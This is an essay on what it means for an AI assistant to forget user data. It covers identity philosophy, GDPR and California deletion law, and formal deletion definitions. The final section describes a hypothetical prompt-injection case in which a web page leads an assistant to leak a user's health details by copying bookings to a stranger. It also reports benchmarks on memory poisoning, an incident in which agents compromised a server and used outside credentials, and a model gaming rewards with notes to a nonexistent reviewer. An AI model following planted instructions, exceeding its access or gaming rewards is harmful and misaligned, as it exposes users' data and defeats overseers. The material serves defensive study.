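Replay gives the assistant a past that never happened. The assistant originally wrote messages 8 and 10, and Mara read them. During replay, it writes new versions that she never sees. If she asks next week why it recommended morning appointments, it may have no record of doing so and may refer to advice she never received. These false memories aren't even quasi-memories of talking to Mara, because no assistant ever gave her that advice.

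Mara might notice this more readily than anything the provider had deleted. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) distinguishes between what a system preserves, the evidence of continuity a user receives, and the user's judgement that it is the same agent. A replayed assistant with the right tone and knowledge of her work stress would probably seem the same to her until one of these mismatches came up.

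A replayed assistant also raises the problem of branching, because it and the original both continue from the state after message 4. Replay takes time, and the original could still be answering Mara meanwhile. On an early criterion of Parfit's, two people at different times are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and no one else alive at the same time as either is continuous with the other. The replayed assistant would fail this criterion if the provider stopped the original a second after starting the replacement, but pass if the provider stopped it a second before. It is hard to believe that identity could depend on the order of two commands.

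Parfit concludes from cases like this that identity is not what matters. In *A response* (1987), he discusses a person who learns that an exact replica of her will outlive her. He argues that this prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica has her memories, character and intentions. He would advise Mara to ask which connections she wants to keep, rather than whether the replayed assistant is the original. Replay gives her the assistant she wants, which knows about her work stress but not her treatment.

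Parfit also requires continuity to have the right kind of cause. His narrow version requires the normal cause, which for a person is the working of her own brain. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause at all. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a similar test for digital agents, psychological continuity supported by a proper causal mechanism, but nobody has settled which mechanism is the normal one for software. For example, an operator could return an agent to its state after message 4 either by loading a saved copy or by deleting everything written since, and the resulting files would be identical bit for bit. The choice of method could matter on the narrow version, but it doesn't on the widest.

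Some philosophers reject this approach. Reid thought that identity applies only to things that exist continuously, and that memory is evidence of who someone is but doesn't make her that person. Parfit (1982) acknowledges that most people who think about the question agree with Reid that personal identity involves more than such connections. If they are right, counting surviving memories can't show that an assistant is the same one, and it is unclear what could, since the assistant runs only when someone sends it a message.

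### What the agent is

So far, "the agent" has meant the whole working system of model and memory store. On other views the agent is something else, which changes what the provider's claims mean.

One candidate for the agent is the model, defined by its weights. Deleting a memory doesn't change the weights, so the assistant would trivially still be the same agent. Every stranger's assistant that uses the same model would be that agent too. The provider could also replace the agent by upgrading the model, even if Mara's memories stayed the same. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that David Chalmers rejects this candidate because a model is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different conversations.

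Another candidate is the memory store. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) describes current agents as keeping their identity in a single store, which makes it fragile. People with severe amnesia often keep much of themselves through their skills, emotions and the people around them. If Mara's assistant were its store, it would survive a move to a new model but not a complete wipe, and deleting message 5 would change it only slightly.

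But a stored entry can affect the model only if the software fetches it. In older AI designs, a program consulted its beliefs, goals and intentions together whenever it acted. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that language model agents don't. Mara's assistant could have its promise to leave out Northgate on file and still recommend Northgate because the search missed the entry.

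A third view is that the agent is a single conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the thing a user talks to as a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory thread. If each of Mara's sessions is a separate thread, the agent that read message 5 ended at message 6. The agent that booked Eastfield knew of message 5 only through notes, so Mara asked it to forget something it had never been told directly. If the shared memory store joins the sessions into one thread, the same agent read message 5 and received the request, so the request makes sense.

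The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even one conversation contains no lasting participant, because computers in different cities may process successive replies, with only a written transcript connecting them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the key-value cache contains much more information than the transcript. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", researchers found that the model represented the word "rabbit" before starting the second line, and that this steered the line towards that ending. A different model taking over mid-line would have the same words but not the plan. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think changing models mid-conversation probably brings in a new mind, whereas Chalmers counts it as the same thread. If the same model rebuilds its cache from the transcript, it recreates almost the same internal states, so one could say either that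 a new individual has repeated the old one's history or that one individual has had its states restored.

Keeling and Street disagree with Birch for another reason. They think the character a user talks to is a pattern in the exchange between the user and the model, so it can persist when several models take turns producing it. They also argue that a patient's new doctor would presumably be psychologically continuous with the old one if the new doctor were a functional duplicate, with the same memories and dispositions. This comes close to saying that likeness is enough for continuity. If so, an assistant that matched its twin in every respect would be continuous with it, even though the two had run separately since message 4.

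Beckmann and Butlin add two views based on personas, the stable characters that a model can adopt. On one, a new mind begins when the persona changes within a conversation. On the other, a mind is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, wherever it appears. In one experiment, they gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had drifted until the model talked as though it were conscious. They then shifted the cached numbers for the model's earlier replies by about 15% towards its ordinary assistant character, without changing the transcript. Asked "who are you?" ten times with each cache, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original and a "language model" with the edited one. They describe the result as preliminary. But if a provider's edit to the cache changed the assistant's persona, then on the first view it would have replaced the assistant.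 Someone who counts the whole conversation as one mind could compare the change with that of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain and who is usually taken to have remained the same person.

Asking an agent what it is doesn't help, because its answer depends on its training. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained five models to think of themselves as their weights together with their tools, access and memory. These models recognised an identical deployment as themselves in 85% to 100% of responses, and accepted being replaced by one in 75% to 100%. All but one approved of replacement by an unrelated deployment between 0% and 9% of the time. Most of the models objected less to deleting the weights after this training than after training to identify with the weights alone.

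Beckmann and Butlin cite other researchers who think the right way to count AI agents depends on the purpose, and Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks the search for the thing a user is talking to reaches a dead end. A provider should say what it is counting, though it doesn't have to settle the question. "Your assistant is unchanged" could mean that the weights are the same, that the memory store has lost only a few entries, or that Mara won't notice any difference.

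### Answering for what it did

Finally, the provider claims that the assistant is no longer answerable for telling Eastfield about the treatment. Locke's theory gives this some support, since he thought a person was accountable only for actions her consciousness reached. He thought courts could justly punish a man for a crime he committed while drunk and can't remember, because they can't tell real forgetting from pretence. But he also thought that on Judgement Day nobody would have to answer for what he knew nothing about. A court could examine an assistant's files more thoroughly than a drunk man's mind, but it would depend on the provider to show it everything.

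For Reid, the general is still the boy who robbed the orchard, whatever he remembers. Parfit takes a position between the two. He holds that someone with weaker connections to the person who committed a crime can deserve less punishment, and that someone with weaker connections to the person who made a promise can be less bound by it. On that view, a single deletion would excuse very little, because the assistant would keep nearly all its connections to the one that made the disclosure. Replay would excuse more, because the new assistant would share only messages 1 to 4 with the original.

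*How to Count AIs* (2026) approaches the question through incentives. Holding the people behind an AI agent legally responsible requires only a link from the agent to them. But agents also make decisions that those people neither chose nor foresaw, so the law may need to apply incentives such as liability to the agents themselves. That works only if the law counts agents according to their goals. In the paper's example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty. If both are content as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will confess to things Betty did, and the law has to treat them as one agent.

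A rolled-back assistant resembles the second pair of twins. It has the same weights and instructions as the one that made the disclosure, so it probably has the same goals. If a rollback cleared the assistant of responsibility, a provider could load an earlier copy after every mishap, and neither the provider nor the assistant would have a reason to behave differently.

Message 5 supplied the secret, but the assistant's tendency to pass it on to a clinic came from its training and instructions, so removing the message doesn't remove that tendency. An assistant could meet all three standards for message 5 and still tell the next clinic about Mara's next illness. Testing whether it had changed would require giving it another secret and another booking to make.

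If the replayed assistant is a new branch and the provider has shut down the old one, the agent that told Eastfield no longer exists. The provider can still answer for the disclosure if it has a record of what happened. In the same log that confirms the deletion, it can record that the assistant revealed a health detail to a clinic on a certain date, without including the detail itself.

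## What privacy law requires

If Mara lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the company that runs the assistant to act on her request, whether or not the assistant is still the same agent. The law calls this company the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's data.

The regulation contains nothing like the three standards. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026) finds that the regulation's 417 words on the right to erasure leave open how quickly data must be deleted and how deep the deletion must go. A company could remove the data from every cache and disk, or only stop its service from using it. Regulators found 205 violations of the right in the first five years.

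### Which memories the right covers

Under Article 17, a person can obtain "the erasure of personal data concerning him or her without undue delay" on any of six grounds: the controller no longer needs the data, she has withdrawn the consent on which its use depended, she has successfully objected to its use, the controller used the data unlawfully, another law requires erasure, or an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent. The controller can refuse if it needs the data for one of five kinds of purpose, such as freedom of expression, a legal obligation or a legal claim.

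Mara would probably base her request on withdrawn consent. Message 5 is about her health, and the GDPR prohibits most uses of health data without a special justification such as explicit consent. If the provider relied on her consent, her request withdraws it, and little else could justify keeping the message. A message about which clinic is nearest to her office would be less clear, because the provider could argue that it needs such details to provide the service she signed up for.

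She typed her request to the assistant, and Sun and colleagues note that Article 17 doesn't prescribe a channel for requests. In most of the memory systems that Xie and colleagues tested, a request typed into the chat changed nothing in the memory store. If telling the assistant counts as telling the company, a provider using such a system could be breaching Article 17 without knowing about the request.

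The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads this broadly. In the Nowak case (2017), it held that both an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's written comments are the candidate's personal data. Derived memories resemble those comments. The assistant wrote message 6, the session summary and the profile line, but they are about Mara. Northgate's rating of 0.2 is also about her if the provider keeps it in her account, since it records which clinic to steer her away from. A provider that deleted only the results of a search for "depression" would still hold personal data that came from message 5.

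Article 17, however, covers information about Mara regardless of where it came from. If a friend tells his own assistant about Mara's depression, the resulting note is her personal data, although it has no connection with message 5. The tiny change that her chat made to a shared model's weights came from message 5, but it may not be information about anyone.

The article also does not help Mara with the older entry that message 5 displaced, "Northgate is her usual clinic", because the provider has nothing left to erase. She would instead have to use Article 16, which lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.

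### Earlier uses and other recipients

Article 7 of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal "shall not affect the lawfulness of processing based on consent before its withdrawal". Garg and colleagues think this suggests that an organisation may keep the results of earlier processing after deleting the data. They find that odd, because the results can encode most of that data. They acknowledge that their own definition goes further than the GDPR, which they read as requiring deletion of the data but not of what the organisation derived from it.

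That reading is less convincing for Mara's profile. The GDPR counts storage as processing, so Article 7 protects the assistant's past act of writing the line, but the provider needs a legal ground for every further day it stores the line. The reading works better for data such as a monthly count of users who changed clinics, which was lawful when the company made it and identifies nobody.

The assistant chose Eastfield while Mara's consent still stood, so the choice remains lawful, and neither article clearly requires the provider to cancel the appointment. Mara may have agreed to let the assistant remember her treatment, but she never agreed to let it tell a clinic about it. If the provider had no other justification for that disclosure, it was unlawful from the start, and Article 7 doesn't protect it.

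Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the assistant told Eastfield about the treatment, the provider has to tell Eastfield that Mara has had that information erased. Eastfield would then decide whether to erase its own copy, which medical records rules might require it to keep. If the assistant sent only a name and a time, Eastfield never received the content of message 5, and a notice would do more harm than good by revealing that there had been something to erase.

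Article 17 has a similar rule for data that the controller has made public. The controller must take "reasonable steps", considering the available technology and the cost, to inform others who are using the data. Both rules require the controller to pass on news of the erasure, but not to undo what other people have learned.

### Backups, masking and proof

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, examined how organisations handle these requests. During 2025, 32 authorities took part and 764 controllers answered their questions, according to its report *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Half of the authorities had concerns about backups. Many controllers had no procedure for removing someone's data from a backup and waited for a newer backup to overwrite it.

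The EDPB accepts that altering a backup is not always advisable, since organisations need intact copies after an attack. In that case, it expects the controller to record erasure requests and reapply them, as far as possible, to any system it restores. It has not settled how long a copy may remain in a backup before the delay becomes "undue", and says it may issue guidance. Cryptographic erasure would avoid the wait if the provider had encrypted message 5 with a separate key.

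A list of erasure requests to reapply is a trace of Mara's request. The EDPB also recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to demonstrate it, which usually means keeping a record. A provider that follows this advice can't have files identical to those of the never-saw twin, so the GDPR can hardly require the counterfactual standard for every file a company holds.

Some controllers anonymise data instead of deleting it, often because they want to keep statistics. The EDPB found that several had only replaced names with codes or masked part of the data, which does not satisfy the duty to erase. If the provider replaced Mara's name in her profile with a number, it could still look up whose number it was.

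An organisation can't excuse itself by saying it doesn't know where the data is. Sun and colleagues describe the case of Clearview AI, which trained a facial recognition system on billions of images from the internet. When people asked it to delete their data, the company could not identify all their photos because it had never labelled them, and several regulators fined it in 2022. A provider whose memory system records no lineage could be in the same position.

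### When information stops being personal

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, part of the regulation's introductory text, whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller or another person. Relevant factors include the cost of identifying the person, the time it would take and the technology available. This is a version of the accessibility standard in which the observer makes a reasonable effort and may be the provider itself.

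Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. In EDPS v SRB (2025), the Court of Justice held that data carrying codes instead of names may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way of finding out whose it is. The EDPB followed this approach in draft guidelines of 7 July 2026. Under them, one dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. A contractor that received only Northgate's rating and a random code might therefore hold anonymous data. The same data would be personal for the provider, because it knows which account the code belongs to. The guidelines were open for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and were still a draft in early November.

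A trained model is harder to classify, because its weights contain no entry for Mara. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that a model is always anonymous once training ends. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in the weights, and encoding information in a form that only software can read doesn't stop it from being about someone. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must both be very unlikely, for every person whose data went into it:

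- someone extracting her personal data directly from the model
- someone obtaining it from the model's answers, whether or not they were trying to

The EDPB describes an acceptable likelihood as "insignificant" but gives no number. Authorities should consider what data the developer used, how it trained the model, and how well the model resisted known attacks. They may expect more of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. Passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks in that test. The EDPB mentions differential privacy as a helpful measure but doesn't treat it as conclusive. Nobody has said what value of $\varepsilon$ would be small enough.

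If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it. According to the EDPB, this holds even if the company had no right to use the training data, provided it shows that the model is anonymous. Authorities can still penalise the training, but its unlawfulness should not affect later use of the model. The company may therefore keep what the model learned as long as nobody can recover personal data from it. This fits the accessibility standard and conflicts with the causal one.

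If the model is not anonymous, an authority that finds unlawful processing can order the company to erase part of the training data. Where that isn't possible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, if the order is proportionate. It may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. But this power applies to unlawful training, and the EDPB doesn't say whether a company must change a lawfully trained model because one person withdraws consent. It lists techniques that try to remove personal data after training among measures that go beyond what the law requires. The opinion also doesn't analyse the special rules on health data, so the position of message 5 is particularly uncertain.

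### Changes under negotiation

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed text, quoted in National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in February 2026 that this definition was narrower than the court's ruling.

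On 21 October 2026, the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a different text. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), it keeps the existing definition and adds an Article 25a on when coded data counts as personal. noyb, a privacy campaign group, says the text would take many user IDs and similar codes outside the GDPR. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports this criticism and noyb's account of a new Article 88bis, under which companies that train or use AI would be presumed to have a legitimate interest in processing personal data and so would not need consent.

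As reported, none of these changes rewrites Article 17, but Article 88bis could weaken Mara's position. If the provider no longer relied on her consent, withdrawing it would not be enough. She would have to object to the processing, and the provider could refuse if it had overriding grounds. Health data has separate protection, but *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* in The Brussels Times reports that the Council also backs an exception, with safeguards, for using sensitive data to develop and operate AI.

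The Council's text is only a negotiating position. Talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, which it had not done when the Council acted. The existing GDPR applies until the two agree on a law.

### California's right to delete

The California Consumer Privacy Act, passed in 2018, gives consumers a right to have a business delete personal information "which the business has collected from the consumer". Garg and colleagues quote this clause as an example of the right to be forgotten, but it may cover less of an agent's memory than Article 17 does. Message 5 clearly came from Mara, but the assistant wrote the profile line. That line is personal information, because the Act's definition includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone. It is less clear whether the business "collected" the line from her.

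Mara could reasonably argue that a paraphrase of her message is still information she supplied. The argument is good for the saved fact "Avoids the Northgate clinic; past treatment for depression", weaker for the profile line, and weakest for a rating of 0.2. On that reading, California's right would cover the content of her message even when reworded, but a provider could delete everything that repeated that content and the assistant could still avoid Northgate.

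California amended its definition of personal information in 2024, through Assembly Bill 1008, to make clear that personal information can exist in several formats, including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". The amendment took effect in January 2025. It is close to the accessibility standard, because it depends on whether the information can come out, but it doesn't specify who would be asking or how hard they would try. It also doesn't explain how a business should delete information from a model, so a company might argue that a filter on the model's answers is enough. Mara could reply that the model is still capable of outputting the information without the filter.

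### Orders to destroy models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has instead required some companies accused of obtaining data wrongly to delete both the data and the algorithms built with it. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled FTC allegations that it had collected children's data without proper parental permission through Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. The company had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

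These orders cover an algorithm because it was derived from the data, regardless of whether anyone could recover a child's weight from it or whether it would have been much the same without that child. In the terms used earlier for lineage, the orders are about production and not dependence. Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it has unlearned something, but a company that destroys the model doesn't have to prove that it has.

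Cohen and colleagues explain that algorithmic disgorgement is meant to remove every benefit of wrongly obtained data. They argue that using differential privacy should not protect a company from a disgorgement order. Each person's data may have had almost no effect on a privately trained model, but the model works because of all the users' data together. The remedy therefore has to cover the whole group, unlike a right to erasure, which usually protects one person at a time.

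In Europe, under the EDPB's opinion, a model trained on wrongly obtained photos could stay in use if it was anonymous, unless an authority ordered its erasure as a penalty for the training. Under the FTC's settlements in the United States, anonymity would make no difference.

Mara can't ask for the same remedy. The FTC's orders bind companies that settled after it accused them of breaking the law, so no court has tested how broadly the principle applies. She also gave message 5 to the assistant willingly. Her case would resemble Everalbum's more closely if the provider had trained on her chat after she switched that setting off.

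### Two formal models of the right

The definitions by Garg and colleagues and by Cohen and colleagues try to make the right to be forgotten precise. Cohen and colleagues call the first deletion-as-confidentiality and their own deletion-as-control. Both compare what happened with a hypothetical run in which the person requesting deletion sent nothing, but they differ in which parts of the two runs they compare.

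Deletion-as-confidentiality requires

$$(\text{state}, \text{view})_{\text{real}} \approx (\text{state}, \text{view})_{\text{never took part}}$$

Here "state" is everything in the organisation's memory after the deletion, and "view" is everything other people have seen. The symbol $\approx$ means no test can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage.

This works well for private file storage, where nobody else sees the files. A public message board like the one described earlier fails once Bob has read Alice's post, even if Alice never asks for deletion. No public board could comply, and Cohen and colleagues ask why anyone would post messages that could never become public.

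The GDPR assumes that a person's data may lawfully have reached others before she asks for erasure, since it has rules for informing the recipients. Deletion-as-confidentiality is therefore stricter than the law for any service that shares what its users write. But it is easy to explain. If a company meets it, Mara can know that neither the company nor anyone it dealt with has learned anything from her message.

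Deletion-as-control leaves out what others have seen. Let $q_Y$ be Alice's messages, including her request, and $q_E$ everyone else's. $C$ is the organisation's final state, and $R$ stands for the random choices its software made. The organisation complies if there are alternative choices $R'$ such that

$$C(q_E, q_Y; R) = C(q_E; R'), \qquad R' \approx_{\varepsilon,\delta} R$$

The equality may fail with probability at most $\delta$. The second condition means that the alternative choices have almost the same distribution as the real ones, in the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ sense used earlier. In other words, the organisation must be able to explain its present state plausibly without Alice, whatever she and the others might have sent.

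This is why the board may keep a post that Bob copied from Alice's. A log entry reading "Bob opened Alice's post" would break the rule, because no random choices could have produced it without her.

Cohen and colleagues also give an example where the organisation complies by doing nothing. In its simplest form, a system stores a single 0 or 1, initially chosen by a coin toss that it doesn't record. The stored number flips whenever someone sends a 1. If it started at 1 and Alice sent a 1, it now holds 0. It would also hold 0 without Alice if the coin had landed the other way, which was just as likely. The number contains no evidence of her, so the system can ignore her erasure request.

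### The profile line and the appointment

Both models can apply to part of one person's data. For Mara, $q_Y$ is message 5 and her request to forget it, and $q_E$ contains her other messages and everything Eastfield sent.

Under deletion-as-control, the provider can keep a profile line only if it could have come from $q_E$. As under the causal standard, a line rewritten from message 3 passes, and the old line fails even if the words are identical.

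The appointment shows the difference between the two models more clearly. The assistant always makes this booking after message 5 and would otherwise make it half the time. Eastfield sees the booking, so the provider fails deletion-as-confidentiality as soon as the assistant books. An assistant that deals with other people on a user's behalf is in the same position as the bulletin board.

Under deletion-as-control, Eastfield's confirmation email is simply a message from someone else, and the provider can keep it. The assistant's own note, "I chose Eastfield for her", causes trouble. Without message 5, only half of the possible random choices lead to that note. Consider the other half, the choices that lead to Northgate. They have probability 0.5 under $R$ and zero under $R'$, because $R'$ has to explain a note about Eastfield. The definition then requires

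$$0.5 \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \delta$$

so $\delta$ would have to be at least 0.5, which is no guarantee at all. A memory system that relied on clinics' confirmations, and kept no notes or replies about its own choice of clinic, would avoid the problem and still know when the appointment was.

Deletion-as-control seems the closer match to the GDPR. It accepts that recipients may have the data and focuses on what the controller keeps. But it goes beyond Article 17 in one respect, because it forbids any trace of Mara's part in events, including the list of requests that the EDPB wants controllers to keep.

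### Whether the law requires more than the accessibility standard

There are several reasons to think it does not. Article 17 gives people a right to have data erased, not a right to have its effects undone, and under Recital 26 the GDPR no longer protects data once nobody can reasonably identify the person from it. The right to be forgotten also began as a limit on access. In Google v Costeja (2014), the Court of Justice ruled that a search engine may have to remove certain links from its results. Cohen and colleagues note that Google removes such links only from searches for the person's name, so other searches can still find the page. But that case concerned links to pages that other people had published, so it is a weak guide for a company that holds Mara's message itself.

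The argument for a stricter reading is that people withdraw consent so that a company will stop using their data, as well as stop showing it. If the assistant keeps avoiding Northgate because of Mara's depression, the provider is arguably still using information about her health, even if no file mentions the illness.

For a personal memory store, the two readings lead to much the same result. Almost anything that makes the assistant treat Mara differently from other users is stored in her account and is therefore information about her. If her request covers everything that came from message 5, the provider has to delete the summary, the profile line and the rating as personal data, even without a separate rule against influence. Deleting everything that came from message 5 brings the assistant close to meeting the causal standard. The law doesn't require the provider to meet the counterfactual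 standard, because it allows records of the request and doesn't require the provider to restore what message 5 displaced.

The readings lead to different results when the message has influenced something outside her account. A shared model's weights can depend on message 5 without revealing anything about her, and the EDPB's opinion would allow that.

As of early November 2026, no court or data protection authority appears to have decided any of the following questions for an AI agent's memory.

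| Undecided question | Why the provider might have to act | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Does a request typed to the assistant count? | Article 17 prescribes no channel | The company may have provided a form for requests |
| If Mara asks it to forget only the treatment, must the profile line go? | A reader could guess a health reason from it | It states only a preference, which she may want to keep |
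| Must the provider rewrite a summary that mixes her treatment with her work stress? | The summary contains health data that it has no ground to keep | It could delete the whole summary instead |
| Must it change the Eastfield appointment? | The assistant chose the clinic because of her health | Article 7 leaves earlier uses lawful, and she still needs a check-up |
| Must it change a lawfully trained model after one request? | A model that isn't anonymous may still hold her data | The cost may be out of proportion, and removal methods carry no proof |
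| Does California's right cover derived memories? | They repeat what she told the business | The assistant wrote them |

The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the controller, so if Mara complained to her national authority, the provider would have to show that it had complied, and she would not need to find a surviving copy. The authority can also demand access to the provider's files and systems, which an outside auditor rarely gets. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although the EDPB's report describes a Dutch fine of €6,000 for a controller that had ignored removal requests.

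## What a safety reset requires

Mara wanted message 5 erased because it was true and private. A provider may also have to remove something from an agent because it is false or hostile, often before the user has noticed anything wrong. A safety reset returns an agent that has taken in false, hostile or otherwise harmful material to a state its operators have reason to trust. The operators therefore also need grounds for trusting what is left after the material is removed. If the assistant was already giving away users' secrets before it read a hostile web page, erasing every trace of the page would bring back an assistant that gives away secrets.

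Suppose that on 4 May Mara's assistant compares clinics for her and reads a web page with a false instruction that assistants must copy every booking to a "verification" address. The assistant saves an extract of the page. That evening it writes in its summary that clinics need a copy of each booking, and a week later it writes itself a standing rule: "Always copy bookings to the verification service." By 30 June, when the provider's monitoring flags the address, the assistant has sent a stranger five copies, each with Mara's name and the reason for her visit. In those eight weeks Mara has also told it that she is allergic to penicillin, and on 2 June the provider erased message 5 at her request.

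Nothing in the standing rule shows that it came from a stranger. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites a web page in its own words, producing a note that reads like its own harmless memory. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), an agent may also record a harmful action as a success if nothing penalises it, and the new memory makes a repeat more likely. All five of Mara's bookings went through, so the store may now hold five notes of successful bookings that include the extra copy.

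### Keeping the evidence

When Mara asks for erasure, the provider's staff should lose access to the record too. After the false instruction, however, the provider's investigators need the extract, the summary, the rule and the logs to find out which page was responsible, whether other people's assistants read it, and what the stranger now knows about Mara. The record can therefore stay readable to them, as long as the assistant can't read it and no longer acts on it. The reset has to meet the causal standard for the assistant's actions, and the accessibility standard only with the assistant as the observer.

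The provider first copies the memory store, logs and saved states to storage that no agent can reach, then cleans the live system. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows why the order matters. On 5 July, after finding that its agents had compromised an internal software server, OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while investigating its own break-in, which suggested that both companies were dealing with the same incident. If OpenAI had deleted the files, it would have lost that clue.

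OpenAI treated the models in a similar way. It moved the saved versions of the affected model family to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and stopped training and running models derived from the main one. Staff had reported every workload shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version that had seen little use. The model weights and server files involved are easier to list than the notes of millions of personal assistants.

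Keeping evidence can conflict with privacy. A full copy of Mara's store records her allergy and everything else she has told the assistant. The provider could keep only the instruction and the notes that came from it, but in the first days investigators may not know which notes those are. It seems a fair compromise for the provider to keep a full copy at first, with a short deadline for cutting it down to the relevant parts.

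### Four ways to clean the assistant

Blocking the address is a sensible first step, but if the provider leaves the memory alone, the assistant will still believe that somebody needs a copy of every booking. Yao and colleagues tested a similar policy, which kept a secret out of certain instructions to tools. Agents still leaked the secret through ordinary text in 92% to 100% of episodes, and the leaks stopped only when the researchers added replay.

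The table compares four ways of removing the belief itself.

| Remedy | What Mara loses | What may remain | If nobody knows when the instruction arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the saved extract | Nothing else | The summary, the rule and the notes of "successful" bookings | The operator can still search by content, but may miss reworded copies |
| Delete everything downstream | Any note written with the instruction in view, perhaps including her allergy | Anything the lineage failed to record | The lineage is no use until somebody finds the source |
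| Roll back to 3 May | Everything since, including her allergy | Anything harmful that arrived earlier, and message 5 | The operator has to go further back and lose more |
| Replay from 3 May without the instruction | The assistant's own replies and plans since then | Anything harmful that arrived earlier, and traces in Mara's replies | The operator can start earlier at no cost in memories, but has to know what to leave out |

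*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for harmful memories, can measure how little the first remedy achieves. For each later session in which a search returns harmful content, it records whether the content came from the original entries, later entries, or both. Suppose searches returned harmful content in 20 of Mara's sessions. They returned only the extract in 4 sessions, the extract and a later note in 10, and only later notes in 6. Deleting the extract would clean at most 4 of the 20 sessions, and perhaps fewer, since another harmful note could take its place in the search results.

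A derived memory can also be worse than its source. In an example from *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a payment instruction planted in a supplier's document is marked as valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account. It would have had no reason to do this if it had kept the original wording.

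Their benchmark also tests whether agents can clean their own memory. The researchers ran its 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. Harmful content took hold in 84.2% of cases on average. The researchers then gave the agent a neutral request to tidy its memory, without telling it what was wrong. Agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of the affected cases, but kept every memory they needed in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. A provider that reported only the 86.3% figure would hide that about a third of those removals also destroyed needed memories.

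The results varied widely with the agent program. Using the A-MEM memory system and the same language model, agents made a clean repair in 87.6% of cases under one program and 21.2% under another. The researchers ran each case once, and a language model that agreed with human labels about 91% of the time did most of the judging. Small differences therefore mean little, but a 66-point gap is too large to explain that way. A provider can't rely on a good score that somebody else got with the same memory system under a different agent program.

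Rollback requires a saved state, and many agents have none. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's memory. Rollback undoes good changes along with bad ones. In Mara's case it would bring back message 5, so the provider would have to erase the message again. It could also restore a permission she had since withdrawn, such as access to her bank account.

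Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a rollback of a model in training. In February, the company saw signs that Mythos Preview was learning to collect rewards without doing its tasks properly. For example, the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the behaviour, and changed the training environments to prevent it from recurring. Without those changes, the model would probably have learned the behaviour again. Likewise, if Mara's assistant were reset to 3 May, it could read the same web page on its first day after the reset.

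Replay would rerun Mara's own messages without the page's instruction, so the assistant would learn about her allergy again. It gives the best result of the four in this example, but the provider must have kept the full history and know exactly what to omit.

### When nobody knows when it arrived

Yao and colleagues expect that hostile text will usually be discovered late. A detector or an operator reports it after the agent has incorporated it into its notes, and the user may never have seen it.

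Investigators can trace when the bad behaviour began by loading a saved state in a closed test environment, asking it to book an appointment and checking whether it tries to send the extra copy. If they have 16 saved states and know that the latest one misbehaves, four tests are enough to find the earliest that does, provided that every state after it does too. But the behaviour may have begun later than the instruction was stored. A state saved on 5 May would contain the extract and the summary, yet it might book normally because the assistant hadn't yet written its rule. *MemPoison* (2026) describes stored material that lies dormant until an ordinary event triggers it, and fragments that each look plausible and do harm only when a search retrieves them together. The provider should therefore go back further than the earliest state that misbehaves. Searching the preserved logs for the address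 could show when the instruction arrived.

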